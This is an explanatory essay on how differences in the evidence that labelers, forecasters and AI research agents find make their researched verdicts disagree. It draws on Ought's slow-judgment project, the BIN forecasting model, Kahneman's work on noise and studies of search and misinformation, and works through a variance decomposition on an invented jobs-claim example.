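# How differences in the evidence people find make researched judgments vary

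## What a researched judgment is and why two careful people can differ

A researched judgment is the answer a person gives to a question after looking for information about it. Fact-checkers make such judgments, and so do doctors who examine a patient before giving advice. Two people who research the same question with equal care can still reach different answers, and one common-sense explanation is that they read different things.

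Suppose a governor claims that her state added jobs in every month of her first year, and two people check the claim. One finds a labor department report that shows twelve monthly gains and marks the claim true. The other finds the same report and, a few searches later, a correction from the following spring that changes two of the gains to losses, so she marks the claim false. Neither of them reasoned badly, because a report from the responsible department is a good reason to believe a claim about jobs until the department corrects it. If the first person had seen the correction, he would probably have marked the claim false too.

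Both people in this example are labelers, which means they research a question and their answers are recorded as data. A labeler's answer is called the verdict, and it can be a category such as "false", a rating or a probability. The evidence path is the sequence of queries, pages, documents and people that led the labeler to the verdict. The evidence set is the evidence the labeler has at the end of that path. The two evidence sets here differ by one document.

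Evidence-path noise is variation in verdicts on one question caused by labelers ending up with different evidence sets. The governor's case is purely this kind. Reasoning noise is the variation that remains among labelers who have the same evidence set. It would appear if both people had read the correction and one still marked the claim true because the two losses were tiny. "Noise" here means variation between people, regardless of who is right. Real data contain both kinds, and agreement can also hide differences in evidence. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), some annotators checking medical claims reached opposing verdicts from the same documents, while others could reach the same verdict from different documents.

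The distinction matters most to anyone building a predictor, a model trained to predict the verdict a labeler would reach after research. A predictor given only the governor's claim can't be used to determine whether the next labeler will find the correction, so some of its errors would remain no matter how well it reasoned about jobs.

### Why anyone would predict such judgments

Researched judgments take a long time to make. Ought, a research organization, worked on predicting them with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives five hours as the time a single label might take. At that rate, ten thousand labels would take 50,000 hours. Quick guesses take seconds, and websites collect huge numbers of them for free whenever people click, share or press "Like".

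A system that learns from quick guesses can end up pursuing the wrong goal. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) give the example of a student who wants recommendations for video lectures. A lecture may look useful at first glance but turn out to be full of mistakes once somebody tracks down its sources. A recommender that learns from clicks will keep offering it. They proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones on the same kind of question, then training a model to predict the slow judgments from the quick ones.

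A table from a talk by Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, gives the example of an invented person, Alice, judging Mitt Romney's real claim that he cut state government as governor of Massachusetts. Alice puts the probability that the claim is true at 50 percent after 20 seconds, 40 percent after a minute, 20 percent after 320 seconds and 25 percent after 540. After days of research, her answer is zero. Her early answers are poor but tend toward the right one, and a model could learn how much weight to give them.

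The target in this scheme is Alice's verdict, which need not be the truth. Evans gave two reasons for this choice: many of the judgments people care about depend on preferences and have no true answer, and the "true" labels for political claims are themselves expert judgments, some of them wrong. Predicting Alice's verdict includes predicting what evidence she would find, so a labeler's failure to find a correction is not simply an error to remove from the data, as it would be if the target were the truth.

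AI safety also motivated the project. Evans described an agent that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after long thought, such as five days. Nobody can think for five days about every action, so the agent would need a good prediction of the judgment the person would reach. He argued that training it on signals that are easier to collect might work at first, but that those signals would eventually diverge from the considered judgments.

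### The 2018 project

Evans, Stuhlmüller and their colleagues found no dataset with both a fast and a slow judgment by the same person on the same question, so they built one. They wrote a web application, ThinkAgain, and gave its users two tasks.

The first task was Fermi estimation, or back-of-the-envelope arithmetic. Users judged, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, or whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the smaller angle between the hands of a clock at 1:45 is less than 15 million. The second task used statements from PolitiFact, a website that fact-checks claims by American politicians and journalists, such as Rob Portman's statement that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed. In both tasks, users entered a probability that the statement was true. They aimed for a low squared error, which is the square of the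 difference between their probability and the right answer (1 for true, 0 for false). Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

Every user answered each question three times, in consecutive periods. For a political claim, the user had 30 seconds for a first answer, another 90 seconds to revise it and another 360 seconds to revise it again, eight minutes in all. For a Fermi question, the periods were 15, 60 and 180 seconds. Users could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took less than half a minute.

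| | Fermi estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Online research | barred | allowed |
| Successive periods (seconds) | 15, 60, 180 | 30, 90, 360 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Users | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Questions per user, mean (median) | 12.9 (5) | 6.4 (5) |

On average, between one and a half and a little over two people judged each political claim, depending on which of these totals one uses. That is too few to show how verdicts on a typical claim vary. Eight minutes is also far less than the five hours Ought had in mind, and a labeler with so little time is unlikely to reach the second or third document that might reverse a first impression.

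In an earlier pilot on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, participants had up to nine minutes per political claim and a restricted version of Google search. Evans reported that with more time they became somewhat more accurate but much more confident, and their squared error on political claims tended to rise because that measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving on these claims after about 200 seconds. For the main study, the team recruited volunteers from social media because it had failed to design a payment scheme that would keep paid workers from answering 50 percent to everything or looking up the Fermi answers. In return, Ought offered the volunteers feedback on their accuracy and on their calibration, such as whether claims they called 90 percent likely turned out true about 90 percent of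 the time.

### Search allowed in one task and barred in the other

The team barred online research from the Fermi task because looking up the quantities would have made it trivial. When two Fermi users who had followed this rule disagreed about the whale, the disagreement came from what they remembered, how they calculated or how hard they tried. In the political task, which allowed research, two users who disagreed about Ohio's jobs could differ in all those ways and also in what they had found online.

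Comparing the spread of answers in the two tasks can't isolate the effect of search, because the tasks also differ in subject, time limits and difficulty. A fair test needs the same claims under both conditions, and the project did not run one.

No one can recover the answer from the political judgments alone, either. Evans and colleagues write each judgment as h(q, u, t), a probability that depends on the question q, the user u and the period t, none of which represents what the user had read. In such data, a labeler who found the labor department's correction and one who missed it look like two people with different opinions.

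### What the team thought had gone wrong

Evans and colleagues reported that the dataset had disappointed them for three reasons. Fast and slow judgments were too similar. The questions varied a great deal and there were fewer than 2,500 per task, so the algorithms could not learn which features made a question hard. Variation between users was also hard to tell from noise.

The last fault is the most relevant to disagreement. The team had hoped that users would differ in stable ways, with one reliably good on science and another on sport, so that an algorithm could learn each person's habits as a film service learns a viewer's taste. To test this, they sorted the Fermi users into groups by accuracy on a random half of the data, then measured each group on the other half. If skill differed, the groups that did better on the first half should also do better on the second. The team could not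 rule out that the best two-thirds of users were all equally skilled. The prediction results also gave little sign of stable differences, since a simple regression that ignored who was answering did about as well as anything else the team tried.

The Fermi questions involved no research, so the noise in this test cannot have come from differing searches. The test shows how much spread can come from guessing, slips and wandering attention alone. The problem is worse for the political claims, where the same kinds of noise were presumably present and evidence-path noise may have added to them. A user who happened to find good evidence in one search and poor evidence in the next would look inconsistent, even if his reasoning never changed.

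To reduce the first sort of noise, the team proposed collecting more judgments per user, adding practice questions, making questions less ambiguous, and asking for answers that carry more information than a probability chosen from 20 options. These changes would help with the political claims too, but they wouldn't show what each person had read. In the report's conclusion, Evans and colleagues also suggested that future work could capture more precisely how people deliberate by recording the steps they take, for example "by recording their use of web search". Evans had also listed a scratchpad and Google history as useful data in his talk. Such records would help separate evidence from reasoning, though both sources present them only as a way to model deliberation. Ought has since discontinued ThinkAgain. The instructions for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a later fact-checking dataset, required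 annotators to record all their queries, though for different reasons.

### What search-equipped language models have changed

In 2018 the team tried several language models on its questions and found them hard to train on so little data without overfitting, or learning the quirks of the examples instead of a general pattern. Current models can research a political claim themselves. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested 15 models, since superseded, on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. They scored the models by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weights each of PolitiFact's six ratings equally. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised scores by 233 percent on average.

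DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information and less by how they reason over it. That would make the evidence set the main source of error. Their results support this conclusion less firmly than they appear to, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and a model could do well by copying it. The uneven effect of search is better evidence that what a model finds matters, but it is also imperfect, because between 44 and 59 percent of the answers from the GPT search models linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim.

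Such systems also make it possible to repeat a piece of research without the researcher remembering the first attempt. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of web addresses cited in both by the number of distinct addresses in the two together. The median was just over 0.01, which means that two typical reports, with about 79 addresses each, shared only one or two. The same question, given to the same system, can therefore lead to almost entirely different sources. The study covers one prompt on one system, and two different addresses can carry the same facts, so it is only weak evidence of how far the conclusions varied. Part of the variation in sources can come from the search engine. *DR Tulu* (2025), which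 describes a research model, reports that one query sent twice in quick succession returned noticeably different results, and that the gap widened after a week.

Repeated runs are also easy to study because the software records them automatically. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that ran a company's question-answering system ten times on each of 739 questions. The test needed only the logs the system already produced. Human labelers don't leave a record like this unless someone arranges for it.

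Two further results begin to separate the effects of evidence and reasoning, at least for machines. In *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well models find and organize research papers, scores barely varied across three runs when the input was fixed, and varied more when the systems did their own searches. This is consistent with a large role for evidence. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) added randomness to one part of an agent at a time (query writing, page summarizing or inference) and kept the others deterministic. Final results varied most when the randomness was in inference or at early steps, which suggests that reasoning matters too.

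The evidence may still have mattered despite their finding. An agent of this kind draws an inference after each search and uses it to choose the next query, so a small difference in reasoning at the second step can lead two runs to different documents by the fifth. People research in much the same way. One labeler may read the first jobs report, think the question looks settled and stop, while another finds twelve straight gains suspicious, keeps searching and finds the correction.

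## Splitting disagreement into an evidence part and a reasoning part

If variance is the measure of disagreement, evidence-path noise and reasoning noise add up exactly to the total. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Let Y be a labeler's verdict on one question, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and let E be the evidence set that the labeler ends up with. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, then gives:

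Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|E)] + Var(E[Y|E])

E means "the average of" when it comes right before a square bracket and stands for the evidence set everywhere else. The vertical bar means "given".

The first term, reasoning noise, is how much verdicts vary among labelers who hold the same evidence set, averaged over all the evidence sets. Each set is weighted by the share of labelers who hold it. The second term, evidence-path noise, is how much the average verdict varies from one evidence set to another, with the same weights.

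The two terms add up to the total disagreement. A labeler's difference from the overall average is her difference from the average of those who share her evidence, plus that average's difference from the overall one. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the verdicts' differences from their own mean average to zero within each evidence set. The formula works equally well for ratings and probabilities. With several categories, such as PolitiFact's six ratings, one can apply it to each category (1 if the labeler chose it, 0 if not) and add the results.

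### The governor's claim in numbers

Suppose that everyone who checks the governor's claim about jobs finds the labor department's report (report A). Seventy percent of labelers find only that report, and the other 30 percent also find the later correction (correction B). Of those with only report A, 90 percent say "true", and the rest say "false" because they distrust initial figures. Of those with both documents, 20 percent still say "true" because the two losses were tiny.

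| Evidence set | Share of labelers | Share saying "true" | Variance within the set | Chance that two holders agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A only | 70% | 90% | 0.09 | 82% |
| Report A and correction B | 30% | 20% | 0.16 | 68% |

The share of all labelers who say "true" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. For a verdict coded 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones, so the total variance is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214. Its two parts are:

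- Reasoning: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.111.
- Evidence: 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.69)² + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.69)² = 0.103, or 48 percent of the total.

When a verdict has two possible values, the chance that two independent labelers disagree is twice the variance. Two labelers who each do their own research therefore disagree 43 percent of the time and agree 57 percent. Two labelers given the same evidence set, picked at random in proportion to how many labelers hold it, agree 78 percent of the time.

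The 78 percent is an average over the two evidence sets. If all labelers read both documents, two of them would agree only 68 percent of the time, because the correction is easier to disagree about than the report. If they all read only report A, agreement would rise to 82 percent, but mostly on a verdict that the correction contradicts.

Counting disagreements is also the wrong way to estimate the evidence part, because some pairs with different evidence would have disagreed anyway. Of the pairs who disagree about the governor, 73 percent hold different evidence sets, but evidence accounts for only 48 percent of the variance.

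### A model that sorts variation by whether it tracks the outcome

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), a paper on forecasting, presents another way to break judgments into parts, called the BIN model. The paper applies the model to the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 and sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011.

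They explain the model with a game. In each round, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 0.25 every time. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. The variance of her forecasts is 0.0625, and so is their covariance with the outcome, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Because these figures are equal, all the variation in her forecasts tracks the outcome and counts as information.

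Now suppose the researcher reports an unrelated toss, and the forecaster takes it for the first toss. Her forecast is again 0.5 or 0, with the same variance, but its covariance with the outcome is zero, so all the variation is noise. If she hears one real toss and one unrelated one, and believes both are real, she says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The variance is then 0.1875 and the covariance 0.0625, which leaves 0.125 as noise. Bias depends on the average forecast. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time says 0.36 when she knows nothing, and averages 0.30 when she sees the first toss.

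Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so a forecaster with a large bias has little room left for noise. To keep the two apart, Satopää and colleagues work with unbounded scores behind the forecasts. Each event has a hidden score Z*, the sum of all the signals that bear on it, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster forms her own score Z from whatever signals she has picked up, relevant or not. Both scores follow normal distributions, and Z* has a variance of 1. The three components are:

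- Bias: μ = E[Z] − E[Z*]
- Information: γ = Cov(Z, Z*)
- Noise: δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the forecaster has every relevant signal. Noise has no upper limit. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and 1 − γ is the variance of the signals she has not seen. The formula assumes she is unaware of her own bias and noise. If she knew about them, she would correct for them, and nobody could recover the three components from her forecasts.

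The tournament tested three ways to improve forecasts: a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning, teamwork, and elite teams of "superforecasters" made up of each year's top 2 percent. Satopää and colleagues compared the forecasts that pairs of groups made on the same questions 30 days before the answers were known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error that ThinkAgain's users also tried to minimize. The table shows the model's estimate of how much each component reduced the first group's expected Brier score.

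| Comparison | Questions | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 191 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 87 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained individuals and untrained teams | 87 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 191 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 140 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
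| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 140 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The effect of changing one component depends on the levels of the other two. The team therefore changed them one at a time in each of the six possible orders and averaged the results, a method from cooperative game theory called the Shapley value. Noise reduction contributed most in every comparison, even though the training was designed to reduce bias. The team also estimated that removing all noise would cut a typical comparison group's Brier score by about half, while removing all bias or supplying all missing information would each cut it by about a quarter. They acknowledge that the noise term could also absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out, though simulations and a small experiment gave them some reassurance.

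### Why noise in BIN is not reasoning noise

BIN does not separate evidence from reasoning, so these results don't show that half of forecasting error comes from erratic reasoning. In the coin game, the forecaster who hears the real first toss and the one who hears the unrelated toss handle what they hear in the same way. Their forecasts vary only because the evidence varies. The first forecaster's variation is information and the second's is noise because only the real first toss bears on the outcome.

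A labeler who happens to find correction B has likewise gained information in the BIN sense, while one who lands on a page that misreports the job figures has picked up noise. Both add to the evidence term in the total variance formula. Among labelers who have read only report A, one may remember that departments often revise first figures, which over many claims would bring her verdicts closer to the truth, and another may misread a column. In BIN, the first would be information and the second noise, but both add to the reasoning term.

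The small experiment in the BIN paper shows how evidence can produce noise. Participants watched bots play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, and then predicted the bots' later moves. In the noise condition, the researchers randomly changed three of the moves that participants saw. The model correctly detected the extra noise that these changes caused. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, Satopää suggests misleading evidence as a plausible cause of noise in the tournament too, since people who search widely online are bound to find some. If he is right, one thing the superforecasters did better was to choose what to read and what to ignore.

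*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) separates the two ideas by holding evidence constant. The team trained five versions of one language model, each with a different scoring rule as its reward. On each of 965 test questions, all five versions received the same summaries of news articles and gave five forecasts, so the evidence part of the variance on any question was zero. Yet the version trained on the Brier score had more BIN information than most of the others, and the version trained on a logarithmic score had the least noise. The team trained most versions only once, but the contrast between these two held when it trained each of them three times. BIN information thus depends on both how much evidence a forecaster has and how well she uses it.

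The two methods also need different data. BIN needs many questions with known outcomes, because a single outcome doesn't vary, so nothing can covary with it. The total variance formula works on one question and doesn't need a right answer, but it requires knowing what evidence each labeler had. The tournament data contain only forecasts and outcomes, so an organization can't use the finding that noise dominates to decide whether to improve its people's searches or their reasoning.

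### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote the 2021 book *Noise*, define noise as "unwanted variability", as Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. They recommend measuring it with a noise audit, which gives the same realistic problem to people who do interchangeable jobs. Executives at one insurance company expected the underwriters' figures to vary by about 10 percent, but in the audit they varied by about 55 percent.

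The book divides noise into three types, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each. Level noise is variation between people's average judgments, as when some judges are harsher than others in all bank robbery cases. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, as when underwriters recommend different prices for a specific policy. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

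All three types describe variation, between people or within one person, that arises even when the material is the same. In a noise audit, everyone judges the same file, so the evidence term is zero, and level, pattern and occasion noise are all parts of reasoning noise. When people do their own research, differences in evidence can contribute to all three. A labeler who habitually searches longer will find more corrections and say "false" more often across all claims, which looks like level noise. If she knows labor statistics well, she may find the corrections to job figures but miss those to crime figures, which looks like pattern noise. If she repeats a search a month later and gets different results, the change in her verdict looks like occasion noise.

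The book does cover people who change their minds because of new information, but its treatment doesn't suit the governor's claim. *Daniel Kahneman on the Problem Thornier Than Cognitive Bias* (Newell, 2021) describes a fingerprint analyst who judges the same print differently at different times. The change is noise if the analyst has only the print to look at, and bias if somebody has told the analyst about ballistics evidence that points to another conclusion. That makes sense for fingerprints, because ballistics evidence has no bearing on whether two prints match. But Correction B bears directly on whether the governor's claim is true, so a labeler who changes her verdict after reading it is doing her job.

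Kahneman also told Nesterak that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, which connects his noise to the variance formula. On a single question, the right answer is the same for everyone, so the variance of the errors is the variance of the verdicts. If "false" is the right verdict on the governor's claim, the average verdict of 0.69 is too high by 0.69. Squared bias is then 0.476 and squared noise is 0.214, for a total of 0.69. Most of the error is bias, and much of the bias comes from missing evidence, since 70 percent of labelers never see the correction. A document that almost everyone misses causes little disagreement, so measures of disagreement can't detect how badly its absence distorts the verdicts.

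Estimates of noise from everyday work may also include some evidence-path noise. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance and the other three-quarters to noise. A manager and a colleague usually see different parts of an employee's work, so some of the three-quarters could reflect what each happened to see. It's impossible to tell how much from the ratings alone.

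### Labelers choose their own evidence

The formula holds however labelers get their evidence, but the result is harder to interpret because labelers don't receive their documents at random. Their existing beliefs partly determine what they look for, so the evidence term includes differences between the labelers as well as the effect of the documents.

Suppose that the 30 percent who find correction B kept looking because they distrust politicians in general. With report A alone, 70 percent of these skeptics would have said "true", compared with 90 percent of the other labelers. Suppose also that 40 percent of the other labelers would still have said "true" if they had seen the correction, compared with 20 percent of the skeptics. The recorded verdicts are the same as before, and the formula still puts 48 percent of the variance in the evidence term.

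If a study instead assigns the two evidence sets at random, in the same 70 to 30 proportions, each set goes to a mixture of skeptics and others. Among those who receive report A alone, 84 percent say "true" (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7). Among those who receive both documents, 34 percent do (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2). The total variance is still 0.214, but the evidence part falls from 0.103 to 0.053, about a quarter of the total. The rest of the original evidence part came from the skeptics' distrust. Selection can also hide the effect of evidence. If the governor's supporters searched longest and then dismissed the correction, the verdicts of the two evidence groups would be closer together than the documents alone would make them.

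The 48 percent therefore measures the effect of correction B only if the labelers who find the correction would judge any given evidence the same way as those who don't. The worked example assumes this. *Finding out whether a disagreement came from evidence or from reasoning* explains how to estimate the two parts when the assumption may be false.

### Prior knowledge is also evidence

A labeler who remembers a news story about the correction has much the same evidence as one who finds the story in a search. But if E covers only the pages that labelers consulted, the reasoning term will include the effect of what she remembers.

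Disagreement is hard to split into evidence and reasoning even among people who label short texts for language research, who do no searching. In natural language inference, annotators read a pair of sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) notes that two annotators may bring different background knowledge to the same pair and reach different but reasonable labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) gives an example in which three annotators relied on the text's failure to mention something, while a fourth, whose explanation was classed as "inferential knowledge", chose "contradiction". It also found annotators who agreed on "contradiction" for different reasons. All of this variation counts as reasoning noise if the text is the only evidence, but less of it does if the evidence includes what annotators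 already knew.

Whether E includes remembered facts can change the result a great deal. Suppose that, among the labelers who have only report A, the 10 percent who say "false" all remember hearing about the correction, and nobody else does. Their memory then explains all the variation within that group, which makes up 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063 of the total variance. If E includes remembered facts, that amount moves from reasoning to evidence. The reasoning term drops from 0.111 to 0.048, and the evidence term rises from 48 to 78 percent of the total, even though no verdict has changed.

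Adding detail to E can only move variance in this direction. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, prove the corresponding result for forecasts, that the variance of a well-calibrated forecast never falls as the forecaster's information grows. They also take the idea to its limit by assuming that two people with the same information must make the same forecast, which leaves no reasoning noise to measure. In one of their datasets, 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from the same photographs. The framework still attributes the different guesses to information, on the grounds that each student used a different part of what the photographs showed. They note that a model could let forecasters interpret the same information differently, but that finding out everyone's interpretation would hardly be possible in practice.

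One workable boundary is to count only what a labeler found while researching the question as evidence, because researchers can record it and give it to someone else. Remembered facts then count toward reasoning noise, so a high figure for reasoning noise does not mean that labelers reason badly, since some may know more than others.

### Reasoning decides when to stop

The formula divides variance according to the evidence labelers hold when they finish their research, and that evidence depends on decisions they made earlier. If two labelers read report A and only one is suspicious enough to keep searching, that labeler may find the correction while the other doesn't. The formula then puts the effect in the evidence term, even though it came from a difference in reasoning.

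*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement among annotators into data, task and annotator factors, and warns that these can interact. When a labeler stops searching is a clear case, because it depends on both the labeler and the page she has just read.

With a record of who stopped, one can split the evidence term further. Suppose that 60 percent of labelers stop after report A and 40 percent keep searching, and that three-quarters of those who keep searching find correction B. That gives the same 30 percent as before. Suppose also that the decision to continue affects the verdict only through what the labeler finds. Those who stop then have a 90 percent chance of saying "true". For those who continue, the chance is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 37.5 percent. Applying the law of total variance again, this time to the averages inside the evidence term, gives:

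- The decision to stop or continue: 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.375)² = 0.066.
- Luck among those who continue: 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.037.

Nearly two-thirds of the 0.103 therefore comes from a judgment about whether report A settled the matter. Counting that judgment as reasoning would raise the reasoning share of the total variance from 52 to 83 percent.

Training everyone to keep searching might reduce the evidence term by much less than 0.066. If all labelers continued and three-quarters of them found the correction, the term would be 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.092, only slightly below the original 0.103, because a quarter of them would still miss it.

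## How searches, stopping points and available experts lead people to different evidence

Whether a labeler finds correction B depends on how willing she is to keep looking, what she types, which results the search engine shows her, which of them she opens, when she stops, how she interprets a search that finds nothing, and whom she can ask. Two labelers can differ on any of these. Researchers have measured some of them well and others hardly at all, and the best evidence concerns an earlier decision, whether to search in the first place.

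### Searching can make people believe false stories

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles. The researchers took the most popular recent article from each of five groups of websites: liberal and conservative mainstream sites, liberal and conservative low-quality sites, and low-quality sites with no clear leaning. Participants said that an article's central claim was true, that it was false or misleading, or that they could not tell. Because fact-checking organizations rarely cover articles so soon after publication, the researchers hired six professional fact-checkers and treated their most common rating as the right answer.

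In the search condition, participants had to look for the best available evidence from a source other than the article's author, using a search engine or the website of a source they trusted. If no trusted source had any evidence, they were to find the most relevant evidence from any source, even one they distrusted. They reported their search keywords, the link to their best evidence and how much they trusted it, and then gave a verdict. Participants in the control condition received no such instructions but could search if they wanted to.

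| Study | Comparison | Age of articles | False or misleading articles | Judgments of them | Rise in share rated true (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search group and control group | up to 48 hours | 13 | 2,275 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | up to 48 hours | 33 | 2,020 | 7.1 |
| 3 | Same people before and after searching | 3 to 5 months | 33 | 1,964 | 6.6 |
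| 4 | Same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles only | up to 72 hours | 13 | 772 | 6.7 |
| 5 | Search group and control group, with web tracking | up to 72 hours | 17 | 1,485 | 10.7 |

In the first study, the share of people who rated a false or misleading article as true rose from about 30 to about 36 percent, a relative increase of 19 percent. In the second study, 17.6 percent of people who had correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had called it true switched to "false or misleading".

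The before-and-after studies can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of answering twice. The first and fifth studies avoid this problem because the team randomly assigned people to the two groups. In the fifth, however, 62 percent of the search group dropped out, compared with 20 percent of the control group, probably because the browser extension for searchers was awkward to use. Those who remained in each group had similar demographics, but they could have differed in patience or other traits the team did not measure.

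The ratings used as right answers are also uncertain. The fact-checkers' agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the team kept only the articles whose rating would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. Searching misled people most on articles that the fact-checkers disagreed about.

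Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7 points in the first study and 15 in the fifth, and the effect was larger for articles from low-quality sites. So a search seems to push people toward "true" whenever it turns up other pages that repeat the story. This can increase disagreement as well as error. If all the false articles in the first study had been equally believable, two people judging the same article would have disagreed about whether it was true 42 percent of the time without the search instructions and 46 percent with them.

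Not every study finds that searching increases belief. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after an internet search, with the average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. This comparison also can't show whether the search itself or simply reconsidering the videos lowered the ratings, and the viewers seem to have doubted the videos from the start. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that searching has the same effect on every kind of claim.

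### The wording of the query

In the fifth study, people in the search group installed an extension that saved their Google queries and the first ten results. About 9 percent of the queries were the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77 percent returned at least one site that scored below 60 on NewsGuard, a service that rates the reliability of news sites from 0 to 100, compared with 21 percent of other queries. Part of the gap arose because Google returned the article itself, but excluding the article, the figures were still 57 and 18 percent.

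One headline warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that contained that phrase, 63 percent returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that contained "famine" without "engineered" before it did. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, which are topics or phrases for which search engines have little reliable material to show. Publishers of false stories often use distinctive phrases that reliable outlets avoid, so a person who searches for one of these phrases mostly finds pages that agree with the story.

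A labeler who searches for the governor's own words about job growth would probably find the governor's press releases and articles that quote them. Searching for "job figures revised" is much more likely to turn up correction B, but the labeler has to suspect that a correction exists before thinking of that query.

Wording causes trouble for professional searchers too. In *The art and science of study identification*, Rosen and Suhami (2016) compared two systematic reviews, which gather the research on a question by a stated method. Both reviews were about how well various programs protect children from tobacco smoke. They came out a week apart in 2014, and both teams used professional librarians. One review came from Cochrane, an organization known for its strict review methods. Rosen had led the other, at Tel Aviv University, and Suhami had run its search, so they were partly checking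 their own work.

The two reviews included 61 studies in total, and 35 appeared in only one review. The Tel Aviv search used a filter that picked out randomized trials by their database labels. It missed two trials that the Cochrane team included. The database had not labeled the first as randomized, and its authors had called it a pilot study. The search missed the second because its authors had called their design "quasi-experimental" in the summary and mentioned random assignment only in the body of the paper.

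### The ranking and date of the results

Two people who type the same words may see different results. Search engines adjust results to the user, most commonly by location, and the available material changes over time. No search can find correction B before the labor department publishes it, so labelers who check the governor's claim in January and in June may disagree for that reason alone.

Waiting before searching doesn't always help. The third study by Aslett and colleagues used the same 33 articles as the second, but months later, when there had been time for fact-checks to appear. Searching still raised belief in the articles by almost as much as in the second study.

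Databases also add delays. The Cochrane team searched MEDLINE, a medical database, but not PubMed, a larger one that often lists new papers sooner. The team missed two studies that were already in PubMed. One took more than eight months to reach MEDLINE, and the other took a year and a half.

In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) had two information specialists repeat the database searches from ten reviews, using the original date limits. The original reviewers had reported how many records they retrieved for 43 of the searches. One specialist's count differed from theirs by more than 10 percent in 25 of these searches, and the other's did in 21. The reviewers had often described their methods incompletely, which explains some of the differences. A different count doesn't show that an important study was missing,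 since most records in such a search are irrelevant.

Ranking matters most if poor results change people's verdicts, which the web tracking in the fifth study helps to assess. Of the people who looked up a false or misleading article, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable site in their results, compared with 15 percent of those who looked up a true one. The rise in belief was concentrated among people with poor results. When at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable sites, searchers were clearly more likely than the control group to believe a false article. When every link came from a site with a score above 85, they were about as likely to believe it as the control group. These two cases cover only 42 percent of the search group's judgments, but dividing all the judgments into quarters by the average quality of the search results gave a similar pattern, with belief rising only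 in the lower two quarters.

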